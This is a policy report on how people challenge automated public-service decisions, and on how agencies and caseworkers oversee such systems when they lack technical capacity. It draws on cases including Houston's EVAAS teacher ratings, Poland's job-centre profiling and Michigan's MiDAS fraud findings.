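# Contesting and supervising automated decisions in public services when institutions lack technical capacity

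## How public decisions are automated, challenged and supervised

Public agencies in many countries use software to decide, or to help officials decide, who gets a benefit, a visa, hours of home care or a school place, and whom to investigate for fraud. People who disagree with such a decision have long been able to challenge it through the agency itself, a tribunal, a court or an ombudsman. Most of those routes developed for decisions made by human officials who could explain why they had refused. When software is involved, somebody may have to work out how a program arrived at a figure, or whether a risk score means anything, and claimants, caseworkers, judges and regulators often have no means of finding out.

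Lawyers and computer scientists discuss this problem as one of contestability. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations that followed a workshop of American officials, technologists and advocates, defines contestability as the ability to challenge a decision effectively. Under this definition, a right of appeal that nobody manages to use does not make a decision contestable. A related idea, human oversight, means checking by people who can understand, question and override an automated system.

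### Three kinds of system

The oldest kind of system follows fixed rules. Programmers turn a statute or policy into instructions for the software, which might, for example, calculate a tenant's housing benefit from their rent, income and household size. The same inputs always give the same answer, and anyone who has the rules can redo the calculation by hand. Mistakes come from wrong data or from a misreading of the law, and a misreading affects every case to which the rule is applied. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which went wrong on a large scale, used simple rules of this kind to calculate welfare debts by averaging annual income.

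A second kind produces statistical scores. Developers take past cases with known outcomes and fit a model that weighs the features those cases had in common. The model gives each new applicant a score, and the agency acts on scores above a threshold it chooses. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a system that scores applicants for social housing or unemployment benefit, using demographic, behavioural and financial data to predict fraud or long-term dependency. Such a score describes how people resembling the applicant have behaved, and the applicant may behave differently.

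A predictive model will be wrong about some people even when it works as its developers intended. In an invented example, 10,000 people claim a benefit and 100 of them are committing fraud. A model that catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 honest claimants would flag 575 people, 495 of them honest. The developer could still truthfully say the model is right in about 95 per cent of cases.

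Language models, the newest kind, produce text. An agency can use one to summarize a claimant's medical reports or to draft a decision from a file. The claimant has no formula to check or threshold to dispute. The typical failure is a fluent summary that omits an important letter, and a caseworker who reads only the summary has no way to notice. The output is also harder to reproduce. Landau and colleagues, whose recommendations cover advanced systems generally, argue that a contestable system must be able to reproduce a given decision at the time of the challenge, with the same inputs giving the same outputs, and that this requires version control and thorough records. This is routine for a benefit calculator, but an agency may be unable to do it at all for a language model that a supplier hosts and updates.

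One claim can pass through all three. A language model summarises the file, a score determines whether the claim goes to the fraud team, and a fixed rule sets the payment.

### Automated decisions and decision support

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that rests mainly on the software's output. Decision support is software that gives a score, flag or recommendation to an official, who formally decides. Many legal rules depend on this distinction, including Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

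In practice, it is harder to distinguish decisions made by officials from those made by software. The European Commission describes a public administration that uses AI to assign newly recruited teachers or doctors to posts. Appeals are possible, but staff rely on the software's list to finalise placements, and the list determines the outcome. If officials almost always accept the software's recommendations, an outsider can learn very little from their signatures about who decided.

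Software can affect a claimant without formally deciding anything. When it flags a sickness-benefit claim as irregular, a caseworker judges whether the claim is fraudulent, but the flag can still lead to extra scrutiny, delay or a suspended payment, as the Commission points out. A claimant whose money has stopped for six weeks may have no decision to appeal against, and may not know that software was involved. Landau and colleagues say it is in these background uses that agencies need to take most care to ensure people can tell whether and how technology affected them.

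### The route of a dispute

Countries name and order the stages differently. The British system has nearly all of them, and *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice* (Alshehri, 2025) describes it in detail.

People need notice that a decision exists before they can challenge it, and the reasons should come with the notice or soon after. Without usable reasons, they do not know which fact or rule to dispute. A claimant can answer "Your income exceeded the limit" with payslips, but cannot answer "Our checks identified a risk" in the same way. American courts have held that written notice must use terms the claimant can understand, and Landau and colleagues would add that it should disclose any automated part in the decision and explain what the person must present to contest it.

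The next stage is internal review, in which the agency that made the decision re-examines it. The reviewer has wide formal powers to correct the facts, recalculate the amount and reverse the outcome, usually at little cost to the claimant. But the reviewer works for the same agency, follows the same policy and often uses the same software. If the software applies the law incorrectly, running it again gives the same wrong answer.

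A tribunal is the first independent stage. It carries out merits review, which means it can correct errors of fact, exercise afresh any discretion the agency had, and replace the agency's decision with its own. Alshehri describes British tribunals as cheaper and less formal than courts, and in social security cases the judge takes an active part in the questioning, which ought to help people who come without a lawyer. The tribunal's decision binds the agency, but ordinarily only in the case of the person who appealed. A tribunal that finds a miscalculated award can correct it but cannot normally order the agency to repair its software. Either side may appeal to the Upper Tribunal, but only on a point of law and with permission.

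In judicial review, the judge considers the narrower question of whether the agency acted lawfully, including whether it understood the law, had enough factual basis, used its discretion properly and followed a fair procedure. The claimant needs a sufficient interest in the matter, the court's permission and usually money for a lawyer, and must file in time. A court that finds against the agency can quash the decision, forbid or require an action, or declare what the law is. It usually leaves the agency to decide again whether the claimant should have the benefit, and the agency may lawfully refuse again. Alshehri notes that courts set no deadline for this second decision, which can take months or even years, and that generally nobody checks whether agencies have carried out court orders. The advantage of judicial review is that a court can declare unlawful the policy behind thousands of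 decisions.

Alongside this sequence, people can complain to outside bodies. An ombudsman investigates maladministration, meaning poor handling such as long delays or an agency's failure to follow its own procedures. The complainant normally has to complain to the agency first, and a complaint about a British central government department has to go through a member of parliament. The complainant needs no lawyer because the ombudsman does the investigating. The ombudsman can recommend an apology, compensation or a change of procedure, but cannot compel any of them. Regulators such as data protection authorities enforce their own statutes and may be able to make an agency change how it handles data, but they do not award a benefit the agency refused.

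### Checking one case and supervising a system

Most of these mechanisms examine one decision about one person, which reveals some kinds of error but not others. Landau and colleagues list the main ways a decision can go wrong. Inaccurate data about the individual will usually show up in the file, and an official's misreading of a recommendation may too. Biased training data will not, because a single file doesn't show how the model treats other people. The errors that any probabilistic tool makes, even when everyone does their job properly, will not show up there either. If a program misstates the law, one claimant can expose the error, but correcting that claimant's award leaves the other affected awards wrong.

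In the invented fraud model, all 495 honest claimants might clear their names one at a time without anyone learning that six in every seven flags were mistaken. To learn that, someone has to count outcomes across all the cases. Supervising a whole system means counting outcomes in this way, comparing results between groups, checking that the program complies with the law, and having the authority to get it changed or switched off.

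Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies monitor the number and nature of challenges, because a high rate may point to a flaw in the design. They note that people on low incomes find it especially difficult to contest decisions, that many cannot pay a lawyer, and that free legal services have very limited capacity. A low rate of challenges is therefore weak evidence that a system is sound. They also ask governments to tell the public before adopting a system, so that people can challenge the whole design before it harms large numbers of people.

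### Four parts of technical capacity

An institution needs skills, access, time and money to examine how an automated system works and performs. The skills include reading code, testing a model's error rates, and knowing the benefit rules well enough to see that a result must be wrong. Access means the legal right and practical ability to obtain the documentation, the data, the records of past decisions and sometimes the software itself. The institution needs time for individual cases as well as for occasional audits. Money can pay for skills, access and time, but only up to a point.

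Institutions often have some of these without the others. An agency can pay millions for a system and still lack access to the model because the supplier keeps it confidential. A university statistician may have all the relevant skills but no right to see the data. A court can order an agency to disclose its source code but have no one who can read it. A caseworker may have the score, the whole file and twenty years' knowledge of the rules, but only a few minutes for each claim.

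Fixing one of these shortages does little to fix the others. A court that trains its judges in statistics still needs access to the supplier's files and money to hire an expert. Alshehri draws part of the same distinction, sorting the obstacles that British review bodies face into a lack of transparency, a gap in expertise and a gap in regulation. This typology is based on an analysis of documents, so it is better evidence of which obstacles exist than of how often each one decides a case.

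Not every check needs all four. A tribunal member with the regulations and a calculator can test an award set by fixed rules. Landau and colleagues suggest that how much outsiders must investigate depends partly on the government, because advocates may have to examine methods, code and data, with expert help, if it fails to justify an outcome in terms the person can understand. When an agency must justify its decision in ordinary language, from evidence in the file, those challenging it have much less to examine.

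### The EU AI Act's high-risk category

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes many public-service systems as high-risk. It allows these systems but places duties on the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it and is usually the public agency. Apart from AI in certain regulated products, a system is high-risk if its intended purpose appears on a list in Annex III. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that the list covers software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The list also covers software for school and university admissions and for examining asylum, visa and residence applications. The European Commission includes systems that leave the final decision to a human, such as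 those that make recommendations to caseworkers, flag possible fraud, or answer a caseworker's legal questions about a particular claim through a chatbot. A tool that only summarises medical reports is exempt if the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding, so the exemption relies heavily on the caseworker. The Act covers only systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, so a calculator that merely executes rules written by people probably falls outside it, even if it causes harm. For high-risk systems, Article 77 gives national bodies that protect fundamental rights the power to obtain documents.

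The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The reasons given in its preamble are late technical standards and the late establishment of the national authorities responsible for the Act. The amendment also softened the rule on staff skills. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

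Agencies that already run high-risk systems have even longer to comply. The Act generally does not apply to a high-risk system that was in service before the new date unless its design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to the Osborne Clarke text, the Commission is to report by 2 August 2028, eight months after the duties begin for stand-alone systems, on whether the national authorities have the money, technical means and staff to do their work.

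## Agencies that cannot inspect the systems they run

Many agencies cannot find mistakes in the automated systems they run, because they do not know how the software works and employ nobody who could find out. They ought to be the first to find these mistakes, since they have the case files, the caseworkers and the contract with the supplier.

Agencies usually get into this position gradually. An agency with few programmers pays a company to build a system. The company's programmers turn a statute or policy manual into code, and they have to settle questions that the text leaves open, such as which month a late wage payment belongs to or what the program should do with a blank field. Each answer is a small legal interpretation. The programmers are rarely lawyers, and the agency's lawyers can rarely read code, so a wrong answer can stay in place for years. In Arkansas, a company made mistakes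 when it coded a formula for home-care hours, and some disabled people received too few hours as a result.

The agency's records then gradually stop matching the program. Officials ask for urgent changes after a budget or a court ruling, the programmers make them, and nobody updates the specification. People who remember why a rule exists retire or move to another contract. Eventually the program is the only complete statement of the rules the agency applies. If the supplier hosts the software, the agency may not even have a copy, and the supplier can change it overnight.

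Governments usually buy their AI, at least in the United States. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities and found that five of the cities could not build AI systems themselves. Sometimes an agency acquires AI without asking for it. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed 13 federal purchases in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The review gives the example of a maintenance-tracking program to which the vendor had added a chatbot. An agency that accepts such an addition may have no contract terms covering it, and no way to hold the vendor to account if the added AI becomes less reliable.

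Caseworkers who know the rules well can catch some errors without any technical skill, but automation may reduce that knowledge too. AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, a policy brief from a research project in eight European countries, reports that many caseworkers lose expertise in their own field as systems take over parts of their work. The brief gives no numbers, so the extent of the loss is unclear.

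### Vacancies and old systems

British departments failed to fill about half of the digital and data posts they advertised in 2024, according to *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. Pay is one reason. A technical architect, who designs how systems fit together, earns about £30,000 less in the public sector than the private sector, a gap of 35 per cent. Digital and data staff made up 5.4 per cent of the civil service, against 8 to 12 per cent in private companies. Officials told the committee that they relied too much on outsourcing for the more technical roles.

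The share has barely moved since. Emran Mian (2026), the senior official at the department responsible for digital government, told the committee in July 2026 that it was still about 5 per cent. The target is 10 per cent by 2030, but the government has no clear forecast of its demand for AI skills. *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (Beyond the Vote, 2026) summarises an earlier letter in which Mian warned that departments may be unable to hire permanent digital staff even when they have the need and the funds, and may keep using temporary contractors instead. When contractors leave, they take what they have learned about the system with them.

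GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), reports that during large staff cuts in 2025, a single research group lost 63 employees who had worked full-time or part-time on AI. The IRS intended to use more AI but had not worked out which skills it needed. Its inventory of 126 AI uses also omitted several tools it had contracted for to help build criminal cases, so nobody is likely to examine those tools.

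Old software adds to the shortage. The Public Accounts Committee reported that 28 per cent of British central government systems in 2024 were "legacy" systems, which include, for example, software that its supplier no longer supports or that nobody can update. Of the 72 that the government considered riskiest, 21 had no funding for repairs. In May 2026 the science and technology department told the committee that it could not rank the old systems across government by priority. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) gives its reasons, which include that the 2024 data were out of date and left out local authorities, the police and the health service. In the United States, GAO reviewed 69 federal systems in 2025 and identified the 11 most in need of modernisation. Eight of the 11 used outdated programming languages. Both of the US Treasury's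 systems on the list ran partly on COBOL, a business language that fewer and fewer people can maintain.

AI may relieve part of this problem. When Britain's environment department tried AI tools for repairing old code, its teams did nine months of work in four weeks and then carried on without outside help, according to the same letter. Such tools should therefore make reading source code much faster for agencies that hold it, but they can't help when the supplier keeps the code.

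### The Houston teacher ratings

Schoolteachers in Houston, Texas, sued over such a system. Theirs was an employment dispute, but a person who loses a benefit because of a secret score would face the same problem.

From 2011–12 the Houston Independent School District rated teachers partly by their students' test results, using the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), software it licensed from the company SAS. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, SAS compared the average growth in the test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for that grade or course. It divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have thrown the estimate off, and used the resulting index to put the teacher in one of five bands. An index from −1 up to 1 meant no detectable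 difference from the average, one from −2 up to −1 meant "below", and anything under −2 meant "well below". In an invented example, a teacher whose students fell 3 points short, with a standard error of 2, would have an index of −1.5 and be rated "below". One of the teachers' expert witnesses pointed out that −1.99 and −2.01 fall in different bands although they are practically the same result.

Student performance, which the district measured with EVAAS wherever it could, made up half of a teacher's appraisal until 2014 and 30 per cent in 2014–15. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. It fell well short, but between a fifth and a quarter of those teachers left in each of the three school years to 2014. The union identified twelve members who had lost their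 permanent contracts over low scores. All twelve resigned, retired or moved to other posts without termination proceedings, so no hearing examined their scores.

A hearing could have done little to check the scores anyway. SAS calculated them and treated its equations and source code as trade secrets, which it would not show to the teachers or the district. The district admitted during the lawsuit that it had never audited the scores or paid anyone else to. Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them. They could not recalculate their scores from this, because each score also depended on the results of other teachers' students across the district, and in some years across the state.

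This dependence also made errors expensive to correct. The district acknowledged that mistakes could occur. But it told teachers it would not recalculate an individual score, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, and the new run could change every other teacher's report.

The union and a group of teachers sued in 2014. The district asked for judgment without a trial, and in May 2017 Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith refused on one point, procedural due process, which is the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the state takes away something like a protected job. Under earlier rulings, a teacher facing dismissal must receive reasons detailed enough to show any error in them. Smith concluded that Houston's teachers had no meaningful way to check that SAS had calculated their scores correctly. He relied on a 1982 appeal decision about two air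 traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over urine tests. The controllers had been able to question the laboratory's director but could not have their samples retested, because the samples no longer existed, and the appeal court held that this was unfair.

The teachers lost on everything else, including their argument that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging anyone. Smith wrote that the Constitution allows a government to use blunt tools, and one of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. A school district could therefore keep using a crude measure as long as the teachers it might dismiss could check that their scores had been calculated correctly.

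Smith's ruling meant only that this claim could go to trial, and it never did. The two sides settled in October 2017, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. The district promised not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers who cannot independently test or challenge the scores. It also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and to set up a panel of teachers and officials to advise on appraisals, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the AFT, the national teachers' union. By then the district had ended its contract with SAS. The teachers needed more than three years, two expert witnesses and a union with over 6,100 members to reach the settlement, and few benefit claimants could match those resources.

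### What a contract can secure

Before it signed with SAS, the district could have tried to obtain most of what it lacked. With access to the code and data, an agency or an expert it hires can see how the program applies a rule. Access is much more useful with the right to run the program, because many faults appear only when it processes real cases. A log of each decision's inputs, output, date and software version lets someone reviewing the case a year later see what the caseworker saw. The supplier also has to keep old versions working, because the current one may no longer make the mistake the claimant is complaining about.

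Audit rights let the agency bring in an outsider to test the system on many cases at once. A duty to help with appeals requires the supplier to explain a result to a tribunal by a deadline. The contract can also set the price of explanations and corrections in advance. In Houston, a price agreed in advance might have removed the district's financial reason for not correcting a wrong score.

In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told American federal agencies to include several of these terms in their AI contracts, covering data, intellectual property, testing and dependence on a single vendor. GAO found that such terms can easily be left out. One team at the federal disaster agency used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long, so it could not require the vendor to test the product after the award. Another could not share a model's damage assessments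 with state partners because it had not secured the rights to them. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, officials buying software to help assess benefit claims lacked the experts to set good criteria for choosing between suppliers. GAO did not choose the 13 purchases it reviewed to be representative, but the agencies involved were large and had lawyers and procurement departments.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, sorted 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in Utah, California and Florida. Boilerplate made up 77 per cent of them. Transparency provisions, which include both audit rights and ordinary reporting duties, made up 5.3 per cent, or roughly one per contract. Provisions on fairness and accountability made up about 2.4 per cent, or roughly one for every two or three contracts. These averages do not show how many contracts had no such provisions,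 or whether any agency ever used an audit right it had.

Those are state contracts, and there is little direct evidence about small authorities. The city employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed complained that they had little leverage over AI vendors, and 16 of the 19 worked in cities with at least 200,000 people. A town with two IT officers presumably has less leverage. Many cities also apply their full purchasing checks only above a certain price, so employees can acquire a cheap or free AI tool without anyone looking at its terms.

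Small authorities can make up for some of this by borrowing terms from others. The GovAI Coalition, which American local governments formed to deal with vendors, publishes a standard FactSheet on which a vendor describes its product. A town can ask for one for free. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) call the form widely adopted but note that there is limited evidence on how buyers and vendors use such documents in practice. Because the vendor fills in the form, the buyer still needs a right to check the answers. Britain has promised a national framework for buying AI, but by May 2026 the government had delayed it until September, according to Beyond the Vote.

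An authority that cannot get better terms can still decline to use the product. *Automating public services* (Dent, 2024) describes a British council that bought software to sort benefit claimants by risk of fraud. The supplier would not tell the council why the software rated one person high and another low, so the council could not rely on the ratings, which made them much less useful. Other councils dropped similar systems because the software wrongly classed applicants as high-risk and delayed their payments, or because it did not justify its cost.

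### The case for secrecy

Suppliers have reasonable grounds for secrecy. A company that has spent years on a statistical method can lose it to a competitor once the code is in a public court file. If every government customer insisted on publication, some companies would charge more and others would stop selling to governments. Houston's school district made a similar argument, that due process did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business. Agencies looking for fraud have another reason for secrecy, because people who know what triggers an investigation can avoid it. Dent notes that British public bodies often refuse requests for information for this reason.

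Judge Smith accepted that SAS could keep its secrets, but held that this did not help the district. He reasoned that if an agency cannot give people a fair procedure without revealing a trade secret, it should give up the policy and leave the secret protected. This seems right for decisions as serious as dismissal or the loss of a subsistence benefit, though the agency may have to abandon software that works better than the alternatives.

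The fraud argument is a sound reason to limit what the public is told. It does not justify a supplier keeping the workings of a fraud model from the agency paying for it, as happened to the council in Dent's example. Nor does it justify withholding the facts that raised a particular claimant's score. An agency can ask someone to explain two unreported bank accounts without publishing how much weight the model gives them.

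The usual compromise is confidential inspection, in which an expert examines the system under a legal duty not to disclose it and reports only the conclusions. The teachers in Houston tried this, according to *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses’ Findings about the EVAAS*, a blog post by Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, one of their two expert witnesses, republished by the National Education Policy Center. After months of negotiation, SAS let the other expert, the Berkeley economist Jesse Rothstein, read its code on a laptop in its lawyer's office in San Francisco. Although Rothstein specialises in models of this kind, he could not reproduce the scores. He said the information he had from the district was far from sufficient.

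The account comes from one side's witness, although the court also recorded that Rothstein had failed to replicate the scores even though he saw far more than any teacher could. Reading code in a lawyer's office was a poor test of whether confidential inspection can work. An expert with a working copy of the program, the complete data and several weeks could recalculate the original scores, then change one student's result at a time and see how the scores changed. This would have revealed no more to SAS's competitors than the laptop did. Somebody would still have to pay the expert, and teachers would have to trust the expert's conclusions without seeing the basis for them.

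### Language models that give different answers

Government staff increasingly use general-purpose language models that were not built for their agency. In 2026 the British government closed several AI tools built by its own programmers, including one that summarised policy documents for civil servants. The minister responsible said that widely available platforms had superseded several of them, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). In August 2025 the American government's purchasing agency signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that cover all federal agencies. The commercial models may well be better, but an agency cannot control when they change. When employees use free chatbots on their own initiative, the agency may also have no contract with the provider and no log of the use.

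These models are also harder to check than older software because they can produce two different summaries from the same file and instruction. A language model builds text one word or word fragment at a time, computing a probability for every possible next fragment. The software usually picks at random among the likelier ones, and each pick affects everything after it. Users can sometimes turn off the randomness, but tiny differences in how the supplier's computers do the arithmetic can still change which fragment is picked when two are almost equally likely. The supplier may also have replaced the model without changing the product's name.

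A reviewer who runs the file through the model again can therefore draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose a model leaves a consultant's letter out of its summary in one run out of twenty. A claimant complains that the caseworker ignored the letter, and the reviewer repeats the summary three times to check. The chance that all three summaries will mention the letter is 86 per cent (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), so the reviewer may well decide that the caseworker knew about it and gave it little weight.

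The agency has to keep the original output, the instruction, the documents the model received, the model's version and settings, and any changes the caseworker made. A reviewer can often find what a summary left out by comparing this record with the case file, but the record will not explain why the model left it out. The reviewer could ask the model, but its answer would also be generated text and might have nothing to do with the cause.

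To find out how often such omissions happen, an agency would have to run a few hundred closed cases many times each, count the failures, and repeat this whenever the supplier changed the model. Officials at the purchasing agency told GAO that they do some similar testing, running leading models through a set of performance tests over time, partly to see whether new versions are worth their higher prices. The federal standards institute told GAO that no well-defined universal tests exist yet, so each agency has to devise tests for its own work. A small authority could instead download an openly available model and keep one version unchanged, which would prevent unannounced updates, but it would need computers and specialists to run it.

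A simpler precaution is to require caseworkers to base each decision on the original documents rather than the model's summary, and to cite those documents in their reasons. A claimant can then dispute the decision without knowing anything about the model. The rule works only if caseworkers have time to read the file and do so even when a fluent summary is already on the screen.

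## Whether caseworkers catch the system's mistakes

Agencies that cannot inspect their software often depend on caseworkers to catch its mistakes. Legislators in many countries treat this as a main protection against automated error, partly because it seems to combine a machine's consistency with a person's judgement.

Caseworkers can correct only the mistakes they notice, and some are easier to notice than others. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft for organisations that use algorithms, gives the example of a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary sum look like fraud. Another is an address field that is blank because the person's address is protected. Most people would understand either at a glance. A risk score that is ten points too high is harder to notice because it looks like any other risk score.

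The caseworker also needs information that did not come from the system. If the screen shows only the score and the data behind it, the caseworker can do little more than repeat the calculation. A conversation with the claimant, or a letter the software never processed, gives grounds for disagreeing. The caseworker needs time to consider this information and the authority to change the result.

Finally, caseworkers must be able to disagree with the system without putting themselves at risk. If a manager blames them for clearing someone who turns out to be a fraudster, but never for following a wrong flag, they are safer following the flag whatever the file shows.

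Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Even experts have it. But a caseworker may instead follow the software because they have only five minutes and a strict manager, and training about bias would not change either of those conditions.

### Job centres in Poland

*Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes how Polish job centres used software between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The profile determined which kinds of help a person could apply for. About a third of people were assigned to the third profile, for those the software rated furthest from finding work, and most of them could get almost no help. They had no right to appeal their profile.

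Formally, the software only supported counsellors' decisions. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that it scored the answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the other sixteen during an interview. The counsellor could then change the resulting profile. According to ministry figures, counsellors did so in 0.58 per cent of cases, and just over half of them had never changed one.

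Few counsellors had time to do much else. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. By 2015 more than two-thirds of interviews took four minutes or less. Counsellors who changed a profile had to type a justification and saw an on-screen reminder that the system recorded all changes. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

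A low override rate could also mean that the profiles were nearly always right, but the job centres did not think so. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports a government evaluation in which 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Nobody seems to have measured how many profiles were wrong, which would have been difficult because an auditor cannot look up a person's "employment potential".

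Counsellors also influenced the results in ways that the override rate doesn't capture. They chose which answers to tick, and the list often had no suitable one. The question about obstacles to finding work had 22 possible answers, but homelessness and a criminal record weren't among them. Some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" for a homeless person. Others made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever the scoring produced. This discretion didn't necessarily protect anyone, since the third profile led to so little help.

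Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research on why staff over-rely on software focused on the limits of human thinking. In her mixed-methods study of the Polish system, she identifies four other influences: policy, the organisation, the staff's professionalism and the technology. The caseload and the nervous managers are organisational influences and the on-screen warning is a technological one, and an agency could in principle have changed all three.

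Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the profiling system before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, rather than the government, should have decided which data the system could use. The government then abolished it. Caseworkers' overrides played no visible part in ending the system.

### The most that overrides can correct

An override rate is more informative alongside an error rate. A caseworker can correct a wrong output only by changing it, so the number of corrected errors cannot be larger than the number of overrides. Dividing both by the number of errors gives a ceiling:

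share of errors corrected ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

If 8 per cent of a system's outputs are wrong and caseworkers override 1 per cent of all outputs, they correct at most 12.5 per cent of the errors. Among 10,000 cases, 800 are wrong and caseworkers change 100. Even if all 100 changes correct an error, 700 people still have a wrong result.

Caseworkers are unlikely to override only the wrong results. Suppose 60 of the 100 overrides correct an error and the other 40 replace a right answer with a wrong one. Wrong results then fall from 800 to 780, and the error rate from 8 per cent to 7.8 per cent. A high override rate is therefore no proof of good review, because where there are only two possible answers, overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right.

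Applied to Poland, the formula gives a low ceiling for almost any plausible error rate. If only 5 per cent of the profiles were wrong, overrides corrected at most 11.6 per cent of them. (The formula leaves out the counsellors who steered the answers beforehand.)

Fraud flags need a much higher override rate because so many are false. In the invented fraud model, 495 of the 575 people flagged were honest. An investigation team that cleared 20 per cent of everyone flagged would clear 115 people and leave at least 380 honest claimants under suspicion, even though its override rate might suggest independent judgement.

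To use the formula, an agency needs to know the software's error rate. It can estimate this by having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's answers. If the software got 32 of 400 cases wrong, the estimate would be 8 per cent, give or take about 3 percentage points. At half an hour per case, the check would take 200 hours, and it requires no access to the supplier's code.

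### A child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania

Staff at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seem to have done better than the Polish counsellors. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes how the hotline works. When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener takes the details, searches public records and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county introduced in 2016. The tool gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. If the score is 18 or higher, a supervisor who does not want an investigation must follow an override procedure.

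For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to calculate some scores from wrong inputs, so staff saw different scores from the ones they should have seen. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) compared both sets of scores with the decisions staff had made, and found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. Kawakami and colleagues call this encouraging evidence that hotline staff, as a group, can compensate for erroneous scores, but the finding does not mean that staff caught most of the errors.

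To find out how they do it, Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. The staff relied on details that the tool did not have. They also knew that it predicted removal from home over the next two years, while they had to decide whether to send someone to the house that week. Some of the pressures were similar to those in Poland, since staff felt that the organisation wanted them to use the tool in certain ways. Many still found the tool a source of tension after five years.

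The most important difference is probably that the screener had just spoken to the person reporting the concern. The Polish counsellors also met the people they were profiling, but only for a few minutes, and they spent most of that time on the software's questionnaire.

### Unemployment fraud in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency offers a rare comparison between decisions made with and without staff. In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud. The software compared what claimants and their employers had reported. In some cases it spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt did over a year, so people who had honestly reported no income for their weeks out of work appeared to have lied. It then sent them a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they did not answer within ten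 days, the software could find them guilty of fraud, and the agency demanded the money back plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

The agency stopped making fraud findings without staff in 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. Of about 40,000 findings that the software had made alone, 85 per cent were wrong. Of about 22,600 in which staff had played some part, 44 per cent were wrong. (A figure of 93 per cent, which journalists often quote, comes from an earlier review of about 22,400 of the fully automated findings.)

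The comparison is consistent with staff helping a good deal, but it doesn't show that they removed half of the errors, because cases were not assigned to staff at random. Cases may have reached an official because the claimant had answered the questionnaire, for example, and these could have been different from the start. "Some part" could also mean anything from a proper investigation to a few clicks. Nearly 10,000 of the fraud findings that staff had worked on were still wrong, and a finding of fraud is about the most serious decision an unemployment agency can make about someone.

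### Experiments with professionals

It is hard to know in field studies which outputs were wrong, so researchers also run experiments in which they control the recommendations. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The Centre recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023.

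The researchers had first asked 528 members of the public to do sums for five minutes and to play a game in which they could return or keep borrowed money. They used the results to train models to predict who would do well. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to "hire" or lend to, earning more if a chosen applicant had performed well. About a third of the professionals decided alone, another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

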